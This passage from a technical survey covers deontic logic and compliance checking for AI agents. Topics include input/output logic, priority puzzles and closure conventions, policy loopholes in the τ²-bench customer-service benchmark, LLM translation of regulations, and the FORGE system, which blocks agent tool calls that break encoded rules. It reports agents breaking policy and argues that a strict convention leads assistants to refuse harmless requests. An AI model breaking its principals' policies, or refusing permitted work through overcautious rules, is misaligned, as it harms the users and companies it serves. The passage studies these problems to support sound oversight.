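Explosion can also appear where no rules conflict. In 2026, *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* reported a limited form of it in the latest version of Carmo and Jones's logic. Suppose that if a student's grade is A or B, it ought to be A, and that if it is C or D, it ought to be C. In both situations the grade ought to be "A or C", so under this logic the same holds for any grade from A to D. If an A is no longer possible, only a C satisfies "A or C", so it follows that the student ought to get a C, even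 though a B is available. The proof checker Lean has verified the derivation.

### Input/output logic

Makinson and van der Torre (2007), in *What is Input/Output Logic?*, write each norm as a pair (a, x) of a condition and a requirement. Because norms are neither true nor false, the logic never joins two of them with "and" or puts "not" in front of one. The simplest version of the logic works as follows:

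1. Take the known facts and everything that follows from them in classical logic.
2. Find every norm whose condition is now on the list, and collect what those norms require.
3. Add everything that follows logically from the collected requirements.

In symbols, out(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A))), where G is the set of norms, A is the set of facts and Cn means "all logical consequences of". Facts don't automatically become duties, so the fact that an employee works in sales doesn't imply that she ought to.

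Stronger versions add to these steps. With reasoning by cases, if sales staff and engineers must wear badges, someone known to be one or the other must wear a badge. Reusable output lets duties also trigger further norms, which is called deontic detachment.

Two conflicting requirements would still explode at the third step. The constrained version therefore looks for the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with the facts, and calculates the output of each set separately. Take four rules:

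1. Sales staff must put their laptops in their own lockers overnight.
2. Laptops awaiting repair must be in the IT safe overnight.
3. All laptops must be switched off overnight.
4. Visitors must return their badges.

A saleswoman's laptop is awaiting repair, and it can't be in two places at once. Neither rule 1 nor rule 2 is more specific than the other, so specificity doesn't settle the matter. Four rules have 16 subsets, of which 12 avoid the conflict by leaving out rule 1, rule 2 or both. Only two of the 12 are maximal, meaning that adding any further rule would bring the conflict back:

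| Rules kept | What she must do |
|---|---|
| 1, 3 and 4 | Put the laptop in her locker, switched off |
| 2, 3 and 4 | Put the laptop in the IT safe, switched off |

The cautious answer includes only what both sets require. She must switch the laptop off. She must also put it in the locker or the safe, because each set requires one of those places. No rule states this second duty, but it correctly rules out leaving the laptop on her desk.

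The bold answer includes whatever at least one set requires. The locker and the safe are then each obligatory, but "locker and safe" is not, since neither set requires both. Pigozzi and van der Torre suggest using the bold answer to list the apparent duties the norms create, and the cautious answer for those that remain when everything is considered. Someone who wants to act on the bold answer has to pick one set and stay with it.

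Ten independent conflicts of this kind would produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 maximal sets. The cautious answer would leave out both sides of all ten conflicts, which may be most of what the employee wanted to know.

The method's result also depends on how the drafter divides up the rules. Makinson and van der Torre use a version of the cottage regulations in which the first rule allows neither a fence nor a dog, while the second requires dog owners to put up a fence and a warning sign. If there is a dog, the first rule is inconsistent with the facts, so the method drops it and the owner must put up a fence and a sign. If the first rule is instead split into "no fence" and "no dog", the method drops only "no dog". The ban on fences then conflicts with the rule for dog owners, so the cautious answer no longer requires either a fence or a sign. Makinson and van der Torre leave open whether this is a virtue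 or a vice. They considered splitting all such rules automatically but thought it looked "suspiciously like hacking".

An auditor also needs the unconstrained output, because the constrained method discards any norm that the facts already violate. Its output includes what the owner should do about the dog, but not the fact that having the dog breaks a rule.

### Horty's order puzzle

A superiority relation between rules often resolves a conflict, since a program can prefer the set that keeps the more important rule. But two people can agree on the whole ranking and still disagree about what to do. Horty's order puzzle, which Parent and van der Torre present with three ranks of clergy, shows how:

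- The cardinal, who ranks highest, orders: if the heating is on, don't open the window.
- The bishop orders: open the window.
- The priest, who ranks lowest, orders: turn the heating on.

The literature contains three answers:

| Method | Heating | Window | Whose order is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | On | Open | The cardinal's |
| Last link | On | Closed | The bishop's |
| Weakest link | Off | Open | The priest's |

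Under the greedy method, the agent repeatedly obeys the highest-ranking order that currently applies. The cardinal's order has no effect while the heating is off, so the agent first opens the window for the bishop. It then turns the heating on for the priest, which puts it in breach of the cardinal's order, the most important of the three. The last-link method compares the two orders that directly conflict over the window. The cardinal outranks the bishop, so the window stays closed. But the cardinal's order matters only if the agent obeys the priest, so the lowest-ranking order has in effect defeated the bishop's. The weakest-link method gives a chain of orders the rank of its weakest member. "Turn the heating on, therefore keep the window closed" then has only the priest's authority, and the bishop's order prevails.

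The weakest-link answer breaks only the least important order, which seems a good reason to prefer it. A medical example from Parent also favours looking ahead. A protocol calls for chemotherapy, and this rule outranks a rule against giving it. A still more important rule says that if a patient receives chemotherapy, a drug must keep her white blood cell count at a safe level. When the drug can't do that, doctors postpone the chemotherapy. A program that compared only the first two rules would go ahead with it.

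Some conflicts cannot be resolved by ranking one duty above another. Pigozzi and van der Torre mention Sartre's student, who had to choose between staying with his ailing mother and joining the French resistance. His duties may not be comparable. In other conflicts the duties have equal weight, as when someone owes the same thing to each of two identical twins but can give it to only one.

### What silence means

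When no rule covers an act, a default called a closure convention determines whether the act is permitted. The liberal convention permits whatever is not forbidden, while the strict convention forbids whatever is not authorised. Suppose an employee reports a stolen laptop, and the office's AI assistant could erase its disk remotely, but no rule mentions remote erasure. The assistant may erase the disk under the liberal convention but not under the strict one.

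Standard deontic logic (SDL) has the liberal convention built in, because its definition of permission makes every act either forbidden or permitted. Von Wright's later theory treats permissive norms as separate from obligations, and where there are no permissive norms, it permits only what is obligatory. An empty rule set therefore permits practically everything in SDL and nothing in the later theory.

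Applying the liberal convention mechanically can give the wrong result. Pigozzi and van der Torre give the example of a single norm requiring employed people to pay tax. If a program has no facts about a person, this norm isn't triggered, so no duty rules out "being employed and paying no tax", and the simplest version of input/output logic counts that combination as permitted. The program has to add "she is employed" to the facts before checking whether she may leave the tax unpaid.

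The strict convention has the opposite problem, because no drafter lists every step of an authorised act. A handbook that lets approved staff take their laptops home probably doesn't say they may carry them through the front door. In input/output logic, an act like this has dynamic permission if forbidding it would stop someone from using a permission the norms grant. Broersen and colleagues compare dynamic permission to a constitutional right, since it limits what an authority can forbid.

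Developers of AI agents already apply these conventions, though not always under these names. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, August 2026) presents a method for auditing tests of customer service agents. Each test task comes with a description of how the agent should behave, and a language model rates from 1 to 10 how well that behaviour fits the company's policy. The judge's prompt allows an act only if the policy explicitly states it or a procedure the policy requires necessarily implies it. Any other act is an "invented act" and counts as a violation. This is the strict convention with a narrow exception for implied steps. For example, if the policy sets a baggage fee of $50, the agent may tell the customer so.

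In one task, a customer wanted to cancel a flight, and the expected behaviour was to start by asking for a payment or refund method, as if she were changing her booking. The judge called this an invented act. Under the liberal convention, an unnecessary question is clumsy but breaks no rule unless the policy forbids it.

A second judge in the same audit flags customers' requests only if they breach a listed item of the policy, so a request that no item mentions doesn't count. The audit thus applies the strict convention to the agent and something close to the liberal one to the customer. This is sensible because the agent acts on the company's behalf and the customer doesn't. Koren and colleagues found that the first judge's scores correlated with human ratings of 50 tasks, but this is no evidence for the strict convention, because the human rater followed the same criteria as the prompt.

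### When an agent's error is the policy's fault

A missing or unclear rule can make a sound decision look like a mistake. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (September 2026), Cao investigated how often this happens in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a written company policy. The benchmark stores one correct outcome for each task and fails an agent that reaches a different one.

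Before looking at any results, Cao checked whether each policy clause covered the situation, dealt with borderline cases, fitted with other clauses and relied on unstated assumptions. For tasks that agents had failed, Cao then checked whether the agent had relied on a particular clause, whether that clause was really ambiguous or didn't address the case, and whether a competent human could have defended the same decision. The data came from 1,968 runs by three 2025 models, each of which attempted every task four times.

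The audit found 17 loopholes, 15 in the airline policy and two in the retail policy. Five affected scores, in seven of the 50 airline tasks and none of the 114 retail tasks. The loopholes were situations or borderline cases that the policy didn't cover, undefined concepts, and rules that were clear separately but not in sequence. None was an outright contradiction between two rules.

| Model | Success on the 7 affected tasks | Success on the other 43 airline tasks |
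|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.1% | 64.5% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 42.9% | 48.3% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 35.7% | 40.7% |

Ambiguity explains at most 13% of the failed airline runs in Cao, assuming that the audit found every affected task. Cao doesn't give this share, but the success rates allow an estimate. The three models failed 305 of their 600 runs, and 53 of those failures were on affected tasks. The case studies describe other causes for at least 12 of the 53. Seven Kimi runs broke off because of tool errors or missing data. In three Mistral runs, the model stated a restriction and then violated it, and in two others it accepted a customer's false claim to be a gold member. That leaves at most 41 failures that ambiguity could explain, or 13% of the 305.

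The gap in success rates is weaker evidence than it looks, and the individual cases are more convincing. A task counted as affected only if at least one run failed, while the comparison group could include tasks that every model always solved. Some gap would therefore appear even if the loopholes had no effect.

One clause lets the agent offer a certificate for a delayed flight "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". In the answer key for two tasks, the customer gets a certificate without any change to the booking. GPT-5 treated the clause as requiring a change first. In one run it changed the customer's flights and then issued a certificate for the correct amount, $150, but it failed the task because the flight change made the database differ from the expected one.

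Another loophole concerns basic economy tickets. Under the policy, customers can't modify flights on these tickets, but any customer can change cabin class. A customer could therefore try to upgrade to economy and then change the flight. According to the answer key, the agent should allow this in one task but refuse it in another.

The benchmark's maintainers independently revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven on Cao's list. A random selection of 29 would have included all seven with a probability of 1.6%. The maintainers changed the customers' instructions and the answer keys but left the policy unchanged. In the revised tasks, one customer asks for the upgrade and the other refuses it under all circumstances. Cao regards these answers as still contradictory, which seems too harsh, because an agent that respects the second customer's refusal has nothing to decide. The clause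 remains unclear for any customer who has no view on upgrades. Cao proposes adding a sentence barring agents from suggesting an upgrade as a way round the restriction unless the customer explicitly requests it.

The retail loopholes had no effect because the company's software closed them by enforcing some norms as constraints. For example, the policy doesn't say whether a customer can cancel an order after modifying it, but the system rejects any attempt. The airline's policy warns that the system does not check whether a customer qualifies for cancellation or compensation, so the agent has to interpret those rules itself. Cao suspects that complex policies are harder to build into software, but two companies are too few to test this.

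### Choosing, asking, abstaining and escalating

No single habit served the models well. Kimi-K2-Thinking was the most cautious of the three, and this helped it on the task where the answer key required refusing the upgrade route. On the task where the key accepted that route, it failed all four runs. The right response depends on what the agent lacks:

| What the agent faces | What it should do | Example |
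|---|---|---|
| A conflict that a stated ranking settles | Choose | "Even with approval under rule 2" |
| A conflict between acceptable options, with little at stake | Choose one and say so | Locker or IT safe |
| A missing fact | Ask the user | Is the laptop awaiting repair? |
| An unclear rule, or a serious conflict with no ranking | Escalate to whoever maintains the rules | Does an upgraded ticket still count as basic economy? |
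| An act that no rule covers | Apply the closure convention: act if it is liberal, abstain or escalate if it is strict | Erasing a stolen laptop |

A customer can supply facts and wishes but has no authority to interpret the airline's policy, so asking her doesn't replace escalating. While the agent waits for an answer, it can do whatever the cautious reading requires, such as switching the laptop off. Abstaining isn't always safe. If the saleswoman leaves her laptop on the desk because two rules conflict about where it belongs, she breaks both rules.

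An agent might also create a conflict to escape a duty. In an example that Parent and van der Torre discuss, a woman has promised to attend a party she would rather miss. She leaves home with the coffee machine on so that she will have to go back and prevent a fire. Her duty to prevent the fire is real, but few people would accept it as an excuse. Some logicians infer from such cases that creating a conflict is itself forbidden, though van der Torre and Tan argue that this doesn't hold for every kind of obligation.

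A trainer has to state the convention because a model can't recover it from the rules. Suppose two annotators follow different conventions, so one labels remote erasure "permitted" and the other labels it "forbidden" in otherwise identical training examples. If both labels are equally common, no model can match more than half of them. If one annotator wrote most of the labels, the model will probably learn that person's convention and apply it to companies that use the other one. Training on answer keys like those in τ²-bench could likewise teach a model to guess what an annotator wanted when it should escalate. These are predictions, since Cao only tested models that were already trained.

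A single convention for cases the rules don't cover would not work well for all rule sets. If an office assistant treated everything not explicitly permitted as forbidden, it would refuse harmless requests that the drafters hadn't anticipated. A convention that permits everything not explicitly forbidden would let an agent with access to customers' money take any action the drafters hadn't thought to rule out. Each rule set therefore needs to state whether unmentioned actions are allowed, which rules take priority, and who decides cases the rules don't settle.

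## Checking conduct against regulations over time

The examples so far have mostly turned on one decision at a time. A bank or a telephone company has a longer job, because it must show that procedures lasting days or weeks satisfy a regulation at every point. Legal informaticians call this compliance checking. It usually takes four steps:

1. A person or a program translates the legal text into formal rules.
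2. Someone describes the conduct. The description can be a process model, which is a diagram of all the orders in which tasks may run, or a trace, which is the ordered record of what one agent or process did.
3. A program works out which duties are in force at each point and whether the conduct meets them.
4. The program reports a verdict, ideally with reasons: which rule applied, what triggered it and which act broke it.

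### What goes missing between text and verdict

Translating regulations into formal rules is slow. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, report that an experienced coder manages only four or five pages a day. Translation also loses meaning, because a formal condition is either true or false, while Lawniczak and Benzmüller found phrases in the EU AI Act, such as "strictly necessary", that are matters of degree. Lam and Hashmi (2017), in *Enabling Reasoning with LegalRuleML*, judged that no existing formalism could fully represent the elements of legal norms.

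A translation can turn one type of norm into another. Xue, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Explicating Tacit Regulatory Knowledge from LLMs to Auto-Formalize Requirements*, used language models to turn financial regulations into tests for trading software. One New York Stock Exchange rule defines a "block" as at least 10,000 shares, or a quantity of stock with a market value of at least $200,000. The published translation turns this constitutive norm into a prediction that a block trade of that size or price will succeed. It also joins its conditions with "and" and "or" without brackets, so on the usual reading anything priced at $200,000 or more would succeed, whether or not it was a block trade.

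The description of the conduct also has gaps, because a trace contains only what somebody chose to record. A provider's duty to correct a faulty AI system can depend on what the provider had reason to believe, and a log of completed tasks doesn't show that. The way a model carries facts forward can also cause errors. In the process models in *Proving Regulatory Compliance* (Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and van Beest, 2021), each task makes certain facts true, and they stay true until a later task cancels them. If an employee takes a laptop home and reports it in March, then takes another one home in June, "report filed" will still be true unless some task has reset it, and the checker will treat the second breach as already reported.

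A simple "not compliant" verdict at the last step doesn't distinguish a report that came a minute late from one that never came. Verdicts on whole processes are even coarser. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues call a process fully compliant if every possible trace complies, partially compliant if at least one does, and not compliant if none does. A partially compliant process might therefore have only one compliant trace among thousands. Partial compliance is unrelated to weak compliance, which is a verdict on a single trace.

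### Deadlines and duration

Colombo Tosatto and colleagues describe an obligation by its requirement, its trigger and its deadline. The trigger puts the obligation in force, and what happens next depends on the type:

- An **achievement obligation** is satisfied if, each time the trigger occurs, the requirement holds at that moment or later, and the deadline has not passed before it does.
- A **maintenance obligation** is satisfied if the requirement holds at every moment from the trigger to the deadline.

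In the office handbook, the duty to report by noon on the next working day is an achievement obligation. The ban on taking laptops out is a maintenance obligation, since taking one home for a single evening breaks it.

The same requirement can occur in either type. Suppose an employee leaves her laptop on her desk when the office closes on Friday. On Saturday she comes back and locks it in a drawer, where it stays until the office opens on Monday. She has satisfied the rule "Laptops must be locked away before the office opens on Monday" but violated the rule "Laptops must stay locked away from closing time on Friday until Monday". A drafter who wrote "Laptops must be locked away over the weekend" could have meant either rule, and the word "must" doesn't indicate which.

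Some duties persist after their deadline. A taxpayer who misses the filing date still has to file, and a borrower with an overdue book still has to return it. Legal informaticians sometimes call such duties perdurant. Other duties lapse at the deadline, such as the duty to bring a cake to Friday's party. The two definitions above cannot express this difference because they only consider events up to the deadline. Under either definition, an employee who reports at two o'clock on Monday has violated the obligation, just like one who never reports. A drafter can express the difference by adding a second obligation to report, triggered when the first deadline passes without a report. The late report then satisfies the second obligation, while the first remains violated.

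The definitions also need a rule for obligations that are still open when the record ends. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues assume that the last state of a trace is the deadline for all of them. This is reasonable for a finished process, but a monitor that applied it to an agent still at work would record a violation at ten o'clock on Monday if an employee had not yet submitted a report due at noon. A live monitor therefore needs another possible result, "pending".

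Colombo Tosatto and colleagues prove that if an achievement obligation is triggered twice before its deadline, fulfilling it once satisfies both instances. Suppose employees must report taking a laptop home. If an employee takes one laptop home on Friday and another on Saturday, a single report on Monday morning is enough. A drafter who wants a report for each laptop has to write a separate obligation for each one.

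### A fictional Privacy Act

Exceptions, compensation and time come together in an example from Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*. He invented a short Privacy Act with the same logical structure as sections of Australian privacy law:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order that authorises it.
2. Someone who collects it illegally has a defence if they destroy it before accessing it.
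3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

The Act defines personal and medical information so that they don't overlap. It forbids collecting personal information (A) without a court order (C), but destroying the information unread (B) compensates for violating this ban. It also forbids collecting medical information (D) unless collecting personal information is permitted.

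With a court order, A is permitted, and because A is permitted, so is D. The collector complies whatever it collects. Without an order, A is forbidden, and because A is not permitted, D is forbidden too. These rows cover all sixteen combinations of the four letters:

| Court order (C)? | Conduct | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Anything | Compliant |
| No | Collects nothing | Compliant |
| No | Collects personal information only, then destroys it unread | Weakly compliant |
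| No | Collects personal information only and doesn't destroy it | Not compliant |
| No | Collects medical information, whatever else it does | Not compliant |

The hard case is a company that has no court order, collects both personal and medical information, and then destroys the personal information unread. In Governatori's derivation, the destruction compensates for collecting the personal information but does not make that collection permitted. Destruction can compensate only for a violation, and collecting the information was a violation only if it was forbidden, and so not permitted. The exception in section 3, which allows a company to collect medical information if it is permitted to collect personal information, therefore never applied, and the Act offers no compensation for collecting medical information.

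Governatori presented the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and all of them called the medical collection illegal without hesitation. He calls this only a "pseudo empirical" check, because a true validation must come from a court or another body with the power to interpret such an act.

### Linear temporal logic

Engineers who verify hardware and software often state their requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. Its formulas describe a run, meaning an endless sequence of states. Three operators matter here:

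- Gp: p holds now and at every later state.
- Fp: p holds now or at some later state.
- p U q: q holds at some point, and p holds until then.

LTL looks well suited to regulations because G resembles a maintenance obligation and F resembles an achievement obligation. Programs can also check whether every run of a system satisfies a formula.

Governatori tried to write the Privacy Act in linear temporal logic (LTL). He translated "A is forbidden" as G¬A, "A never happens". Deontic logicians usually define permission as the absence of a prohibition, so "A is permitted" became ¬G¬A, which in LTL is equivalent to FA, "A happens sooner or later".

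Compensation caused trouble at once. The natural way to describe a violation is "A is forbidden, and A happens", but G¬A ∧ A is a contradiction, because G¬A works as a constraint that no run can break and still satisfy. Governatori therefore defined a temporal version of ⊗, the operator from reparation chains. ¬A ⊗ B is true if A never happens, or if A happens and B happens then or later. His translation has four formulas:

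- N1: ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B)
- N2: C → FA
- N3: G¬A → G¬D
- N4: FA → FD

In the hard case, there is never a court order, and the company collects both kinds of information at the first moment and destroys the personal information at the second. N1 is true because B follows A. N2 is true because there is no court order. N3 is true because its first part, "A never happens", is false, and N4 is true because A and D both happen. The run satisfies all four formulas and so counts as compliant, although the company broke section 3.

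The error is in N3. Governatori needed "if A is forbidden, D is forbidden", but the formula means "if A never happens, D never happens". Once A has happened, the translation can't distinguish a permitted collection from a compensated breach. N2 fails in the opposite direction. A company that obtains a court order and then decides not to use it violates the formula, because the translation turns a permission into a prediction that somebody will act on it.

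Governatori argued that the problem is not limited to LTL. After a breach has been compensated, the situation is still legally acceptable. A logic that defines an act as permitted whenever it occurs in at least one acceptable situation will therefore classify the breach as permitted. He wrote that the paradox also arises in standard deontic logic (SDL) and conjectured that it arises in any logic that defines permission this way.

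### The defence of temporal logic

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the fault lies in the translation. "Permitted" and "will eventually happen" have completely different meanings, so a translation that equates them was bound to fail. They left permission out and described the runs that deserve each verdict:

- **Fully compliant:** G(C ∨ (¬C ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬D)). At every moment there is a court order, or nobody collects anything.
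- **Weakly compliant:** F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G((¬C ∧ A) → FB) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D). At least one illegal collection of personal information occurs, destruction follows each one, and nobody collects medical information without an order.
- **Violating:** F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬FB))). At some moment without an order, someone collects medical information, or collects personal information that nobody ever destroys.

Every run fits exactly one of these descriptions. The hard case is a violation, because D happens without C.

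Governatori had anticipated this reply. He accepted that his paradox concerned one formalisation and didn't show that LTL could not describe the right runs. He objected that people must first work out which norms are in force and which runs break them, so the formulas record conclusions reached by other means.

This matters if, for example, parliament amends the Act so that a person's consent also permits the collection of personal information. A system that represents permissions needs one new rule, and the permission to collect medical information then follows from section 3. In Alechina and colleagues' formulas, somebody has to replace all six occurrences of C with "C or consent". A defender of the formulas could define an abbreviation for "A is permitted" and change only that, but deciding what belongs in the abbreviation is the normative reasoning Governatori had in mind. Experts can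 do this once for a regulation that seldom changes, but a rule-follower that receives new rule sets after training has to do it itself.

Alechina and colleagues also point out a weakness that their formulas share with Governatori's: FB sets no time limit on destroying the data. A company that still holds the data after ten years might destroy it tomorrow, so a monitor watching an unfinished run could never report a failure to destroy it. They suggest a time limit, or a rule that nobody may read the data until someone destroys it. A monitor can detect a breach of that rule as soon as somebody opens the file.

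### The cost of checking

Checking one finished trace takes little computation, since a program can go through the states once for each obligation. Certifying a process model takes more because the program has to cover every trace the model allows, and thirty independent either/or choices allow more than a billion traces.

Colombo Tosatto and colleagues proved in their 2021 paper that certifying full compliance is coNP-complete, even for a single obligation that is always in force. One offending trace is enough to show that a process is not fully compliant, but no method can certify full compliance in polynomial time on every model unless P = NP. The theorem applies to processes with properly nested parts and no loops, so each task runs at most once. It also depends on allowing compound formulas in obligations, such as "the laptop is encrypted or in the safe".

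The proof reduces recognising tautologies, a coNP-complete problem, to checking whether every trace of a process complies. For any formula, it builds a process that first sets every variable to true, then makes one choice per variable to set it to true or false. Together, the traces pass through every possible combination of values. The process has one maintenance obligation, that the formula must hold throughout, so every trace complies exactly when the formula is a tautology.

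Simpler obligations remove the difficulty. *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation* (Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Van Beest, 2020) presents a polynomial-time method for checking the same kind of process against any number of conditional obligations, as long as each requirement, trigger and deadline is a single proposition or its negation.

| Question about the process | Single propositions | Compound formulas |
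|---|---|---|
| Does every trace comply? | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Does some trace comply with one obligation that is always in force? | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Does some trace comply with several obligations? | NP-complete | NP-complete |

The last row matters for planning because finding a lawful route through a process can be harder than confirming that all routes are lawful. Each obligation may be easy to meet alone, but a choice that satisfies one can make it impossible to satisfy another.

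These results don't transfer directly to a language-model agent, which can call its tools in almost any order and any number of times. Nobody has a loop-free diagram of everything it might do. But a developer can check each action as the agent proposes it, which takes little computation once the rules are formalized.

### Language models as translators of law

Horner and colleagues tested whether language models could do the translating. They gave eight models from 2024 and 2025 the sections on complaint handling in an Australian telecommunications code, 22 snippets in all, and asked for rules in defeasible deontic logic. The prompt contained three worked examples and told the model to define the basic facts first, then the if–then structure, then the type of norm. A typical output was:

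complaint(X), consentConsumer(X) ⇒ [P] closeComplaint(X)

This means that if X is a complaint and the consumer consents, the company may close it. The researchers judged each snippet's translation for completeness and each rule for syntax, meaning, type of norm, conditions and the naming of facts. They also compared some of the output with an expert encoding of the same sections, which contained 52 rules. A full match required the same conditions and the same conclusion:

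| Set-up | Rules produced | Full matches | Share of output that matched | Share of expert rules found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, one snippet at a time | 57 | 36 | 63% | 69% |
| GPT-4o, one snippet at a time | 47 | 32 | 68% | 62% |
| GPT-4o, all snippets at once | 36 | 29 | 81% | 56% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on 44 other snippets | 45 | 36 | 80% | 69% |

Even the best set-ups missed 16 of the 52 expert rules. However, some mismatches were the expert's fault. For example, one clause requires the company to explain its priorities to customers who ask for urgent treatment. The expert encoding omitted this duty, so models that included it lost marks.

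In this comparison, the models always chose correctly between obligation, permission and prohibition, but they made mistakes in how the rules fitted together. In one experiment, a model listed four circumstances in which a company may close a complaint but left out the general rule against closing one, so the exceptions had no rule to apply to. Other translations joined conditions with "and" where the law had "or", or gave a rule too many conditions.

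The models repeatedly mishandled cross-references. One clause lets a company close a complaint if it has complied with certain later clauses. The models invented a fact for this, such as "clause 8.2.1(c) complied with", but no rule for the later clauses made that fact true, so the permission could never apply. The models also gave one fact several names, including "resolveIn15Days" and "resolvedBy15Days", which a program treats as unrelated. Because the deadline appears only as part of the name, the program also can't work out that day 16 is late. When given a list of names already in use, the models reused them in the wrong places.

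The study left out the superiority relation, which ranks conflicting rules, since the code rarely required it. This affects how to read the scores, because the researchers marked down a clumsy translation that would have worked as it stood. It banned closing a complaint "if there is no consent and no compliance with the other clauses". The researchers preferred a general ban with separate permissions, but without a ranking, a general ban and an applicable permission block each other, and the program can prove neither.

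Human experts disagree about such translations too. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders independently encoded the same parts of the Australian Copyright Act. Only about 3% of their rules agreed in meaning. After they settled on a common vocabulary, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%. The models' 69% isn't directly comparable, since the text was different and the prompt included examples of the desired style. Still, a model's encoding can differ from one expert's without being wrong. Comparing the verdicts that two encodings give on the same cases would be more informative.

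Newer models do well on a looser measure. Xue and colleagues had GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 formalise 19 financial regulations, with a program that checked the syntax and sent faulty output back for correction. The results scored 89% for token overlap with an expert-corrected version. Writing "and" in place of "or" barely lowers that score, though it can reverse a verdict.

### Compiling customer-service rules into Datalog

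*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a system that checks each action an agent attempts against formal rules before the action takes effect. The rules are written in Datalog, a language originally designed for querying databases. A language model can translate them from ordinary text, and users then check that every requirement in the text has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the text.

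When an agent tries to use a tool, FORGE gathers facts about the proposed call and the earlier events that may have influenced it. If the rules derive "deny", FORGE blocks the call and returns the reason to the agent. If they derive only "allow", the call goes ahead. If they derive neither, a preset default applies. One airline rule denies any booking that includes checked bags the customer didn't request.

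The researchers tested FORGE on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each attempted every task four times with FORGE and four times without it. The models had the written policy in both conditions.

| Measure | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, average success | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Airline, tasks solved in all four attempts | 58.0% | 67.3% |
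| Retail, average success | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Retail, tasks solved in all four attempts | 71.9% | 74.6% |

GPT-5.2 gained the most on the airline tasks, from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. The airline gain came from the 33 combinations of task and model where FORGE blocked a call, on which success rose from 38.6% to 69.7%. On the other 117, success stayed at 84.8%. An agent that learned why a call had been blocked could often find a permitted way to finish the task.

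Early reports of FORGE showed larger gains. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) cites a rise in compliance from 48% to 93% for the first version, and *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) cites a rise in successful trials from 58% to 98% on six selected tasks. The full benchmark contains many tasks where agents rarely break a rule, so there is less room for improvement.

FORGE blocked 93 calls in the airline trials and 153 in the retail trials. The benchmark's scores would not have reflected some of the breaches. In 17 retail trials without FORGE, agents looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, and 13 of those trials received full marks.

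The protection covers only rules that somebody has encoded well. Both companies' policies allow only one tool call at a time, but the Datalog version omitted this rule. In airline turns that included tool calls, agents made several at once 34.0% of the time with FORGE and 34.5% without it. The encoded airline rules also accept a customer's confirmation from any earlier point in the conversation, so a "yes" to one change could authorise the cancellation of a different booking.

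Yu and colleagues measured violations before and after enforcement more directly, using a similar system without Datalog. On the airline tasks, a small open model working without the system broke an encoded clause in 234 of its 353 state-changing calls. With the system, it did so in 3 of 116. The number of compliant calls fell only from 119 to 113, so the system mostly removed violations rather than compliant calls. On the retail tasks, the violation rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. A more lenient reading of the clause about customer confirmation lowers the airline violation rate without the system from 66.3% to 36.8%.

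Their translations had some of the same faults as Horner and colleagues'. "Authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two for authenticating users, until the agent had authenticated the user, so no conversation could proceed. Automatic checks that used neither a theorem prover nor another language model repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate airline rules for structural defects like this one.

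Both systems work by blocking calls, which suits prohibitions and duties that must come before some other act. In another test of FORGE, for example, a coding agent could not publish its changes until a security scan had covered every recent edit. But blocking cannot ensure that an agent files a report by noon on Monday, because an agent that does nothing proposes no call to block. The developer can hold up the agent's other work until it files the report, or have a separate program send a reminder.

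## Agents that represent norms explicitly

FORGE and similar systems check an agent's actions from outside, so the agent doesn't need to represent the rules itself. Researchers have also built agents that store norms and consult them when deciding what to do.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Most of these designs extend the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. A BDI agent's beliefs are what it takes to be true of the world, its desires are the outcomes it favours, and its intentions are the goals and plans it has committed to. In practice, a programmer gives the agent a library of plans, each listing the goal it serves, the conditions under which it can run, and its steps. In *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues use the example of an agent that has to get to work. It can walk if the distance is short, drive if it has a car, share a ride, or take the train.

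If a norm requires passengers to have a valid ticket or pay a fine, an agent that represents the norm can add buying a ticket to its plan, ride without one and risk the fine, or walk instead. A plain BDI agent can't make this choice because it doesn't represent the rule. It buys a ticket if its programmer wrote that step into the plan, and otherwise rides without one. In *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg therefore represent obligations, norms and desires separately from goals, so that the agent can weigh an obligation against a desire before it chooses a goal.

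### BOID as an algorithm

Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001), in *The BOID Architecture*, turned this competition into a short procedure. A BOID agent has four sets of "if … then" rules, for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, and a priority order among them. It decides what to do as follows:

1. Start with a set containing only the agent's observations, which no rule can override.
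2. Find the rules whose conditions are in the set and whose conclusions don't contradict it.
3. Of those that would add something new, apply the one with the highest priority. Add its conclusion and everything that follows logically.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no rule adds anything.

The finished set is called an extension, and a planner turns it into actions.

Suppose an agent has observed that it has no approval to take a laptop home. It has one desire, to take the laptop, and two obligations: to leave the laptop if there is no approval, and to report taking the laptop if it does so without approval.

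| Priority order | Applied first | Blocked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, intentions, obligations, desires | "Leave the laptop" | The desire to take it | Leaves the laptop |
| Beliefs, intentions, desires, obligations | The desire to take it | "Leave the laptop" | Takes the laptop and reports it |

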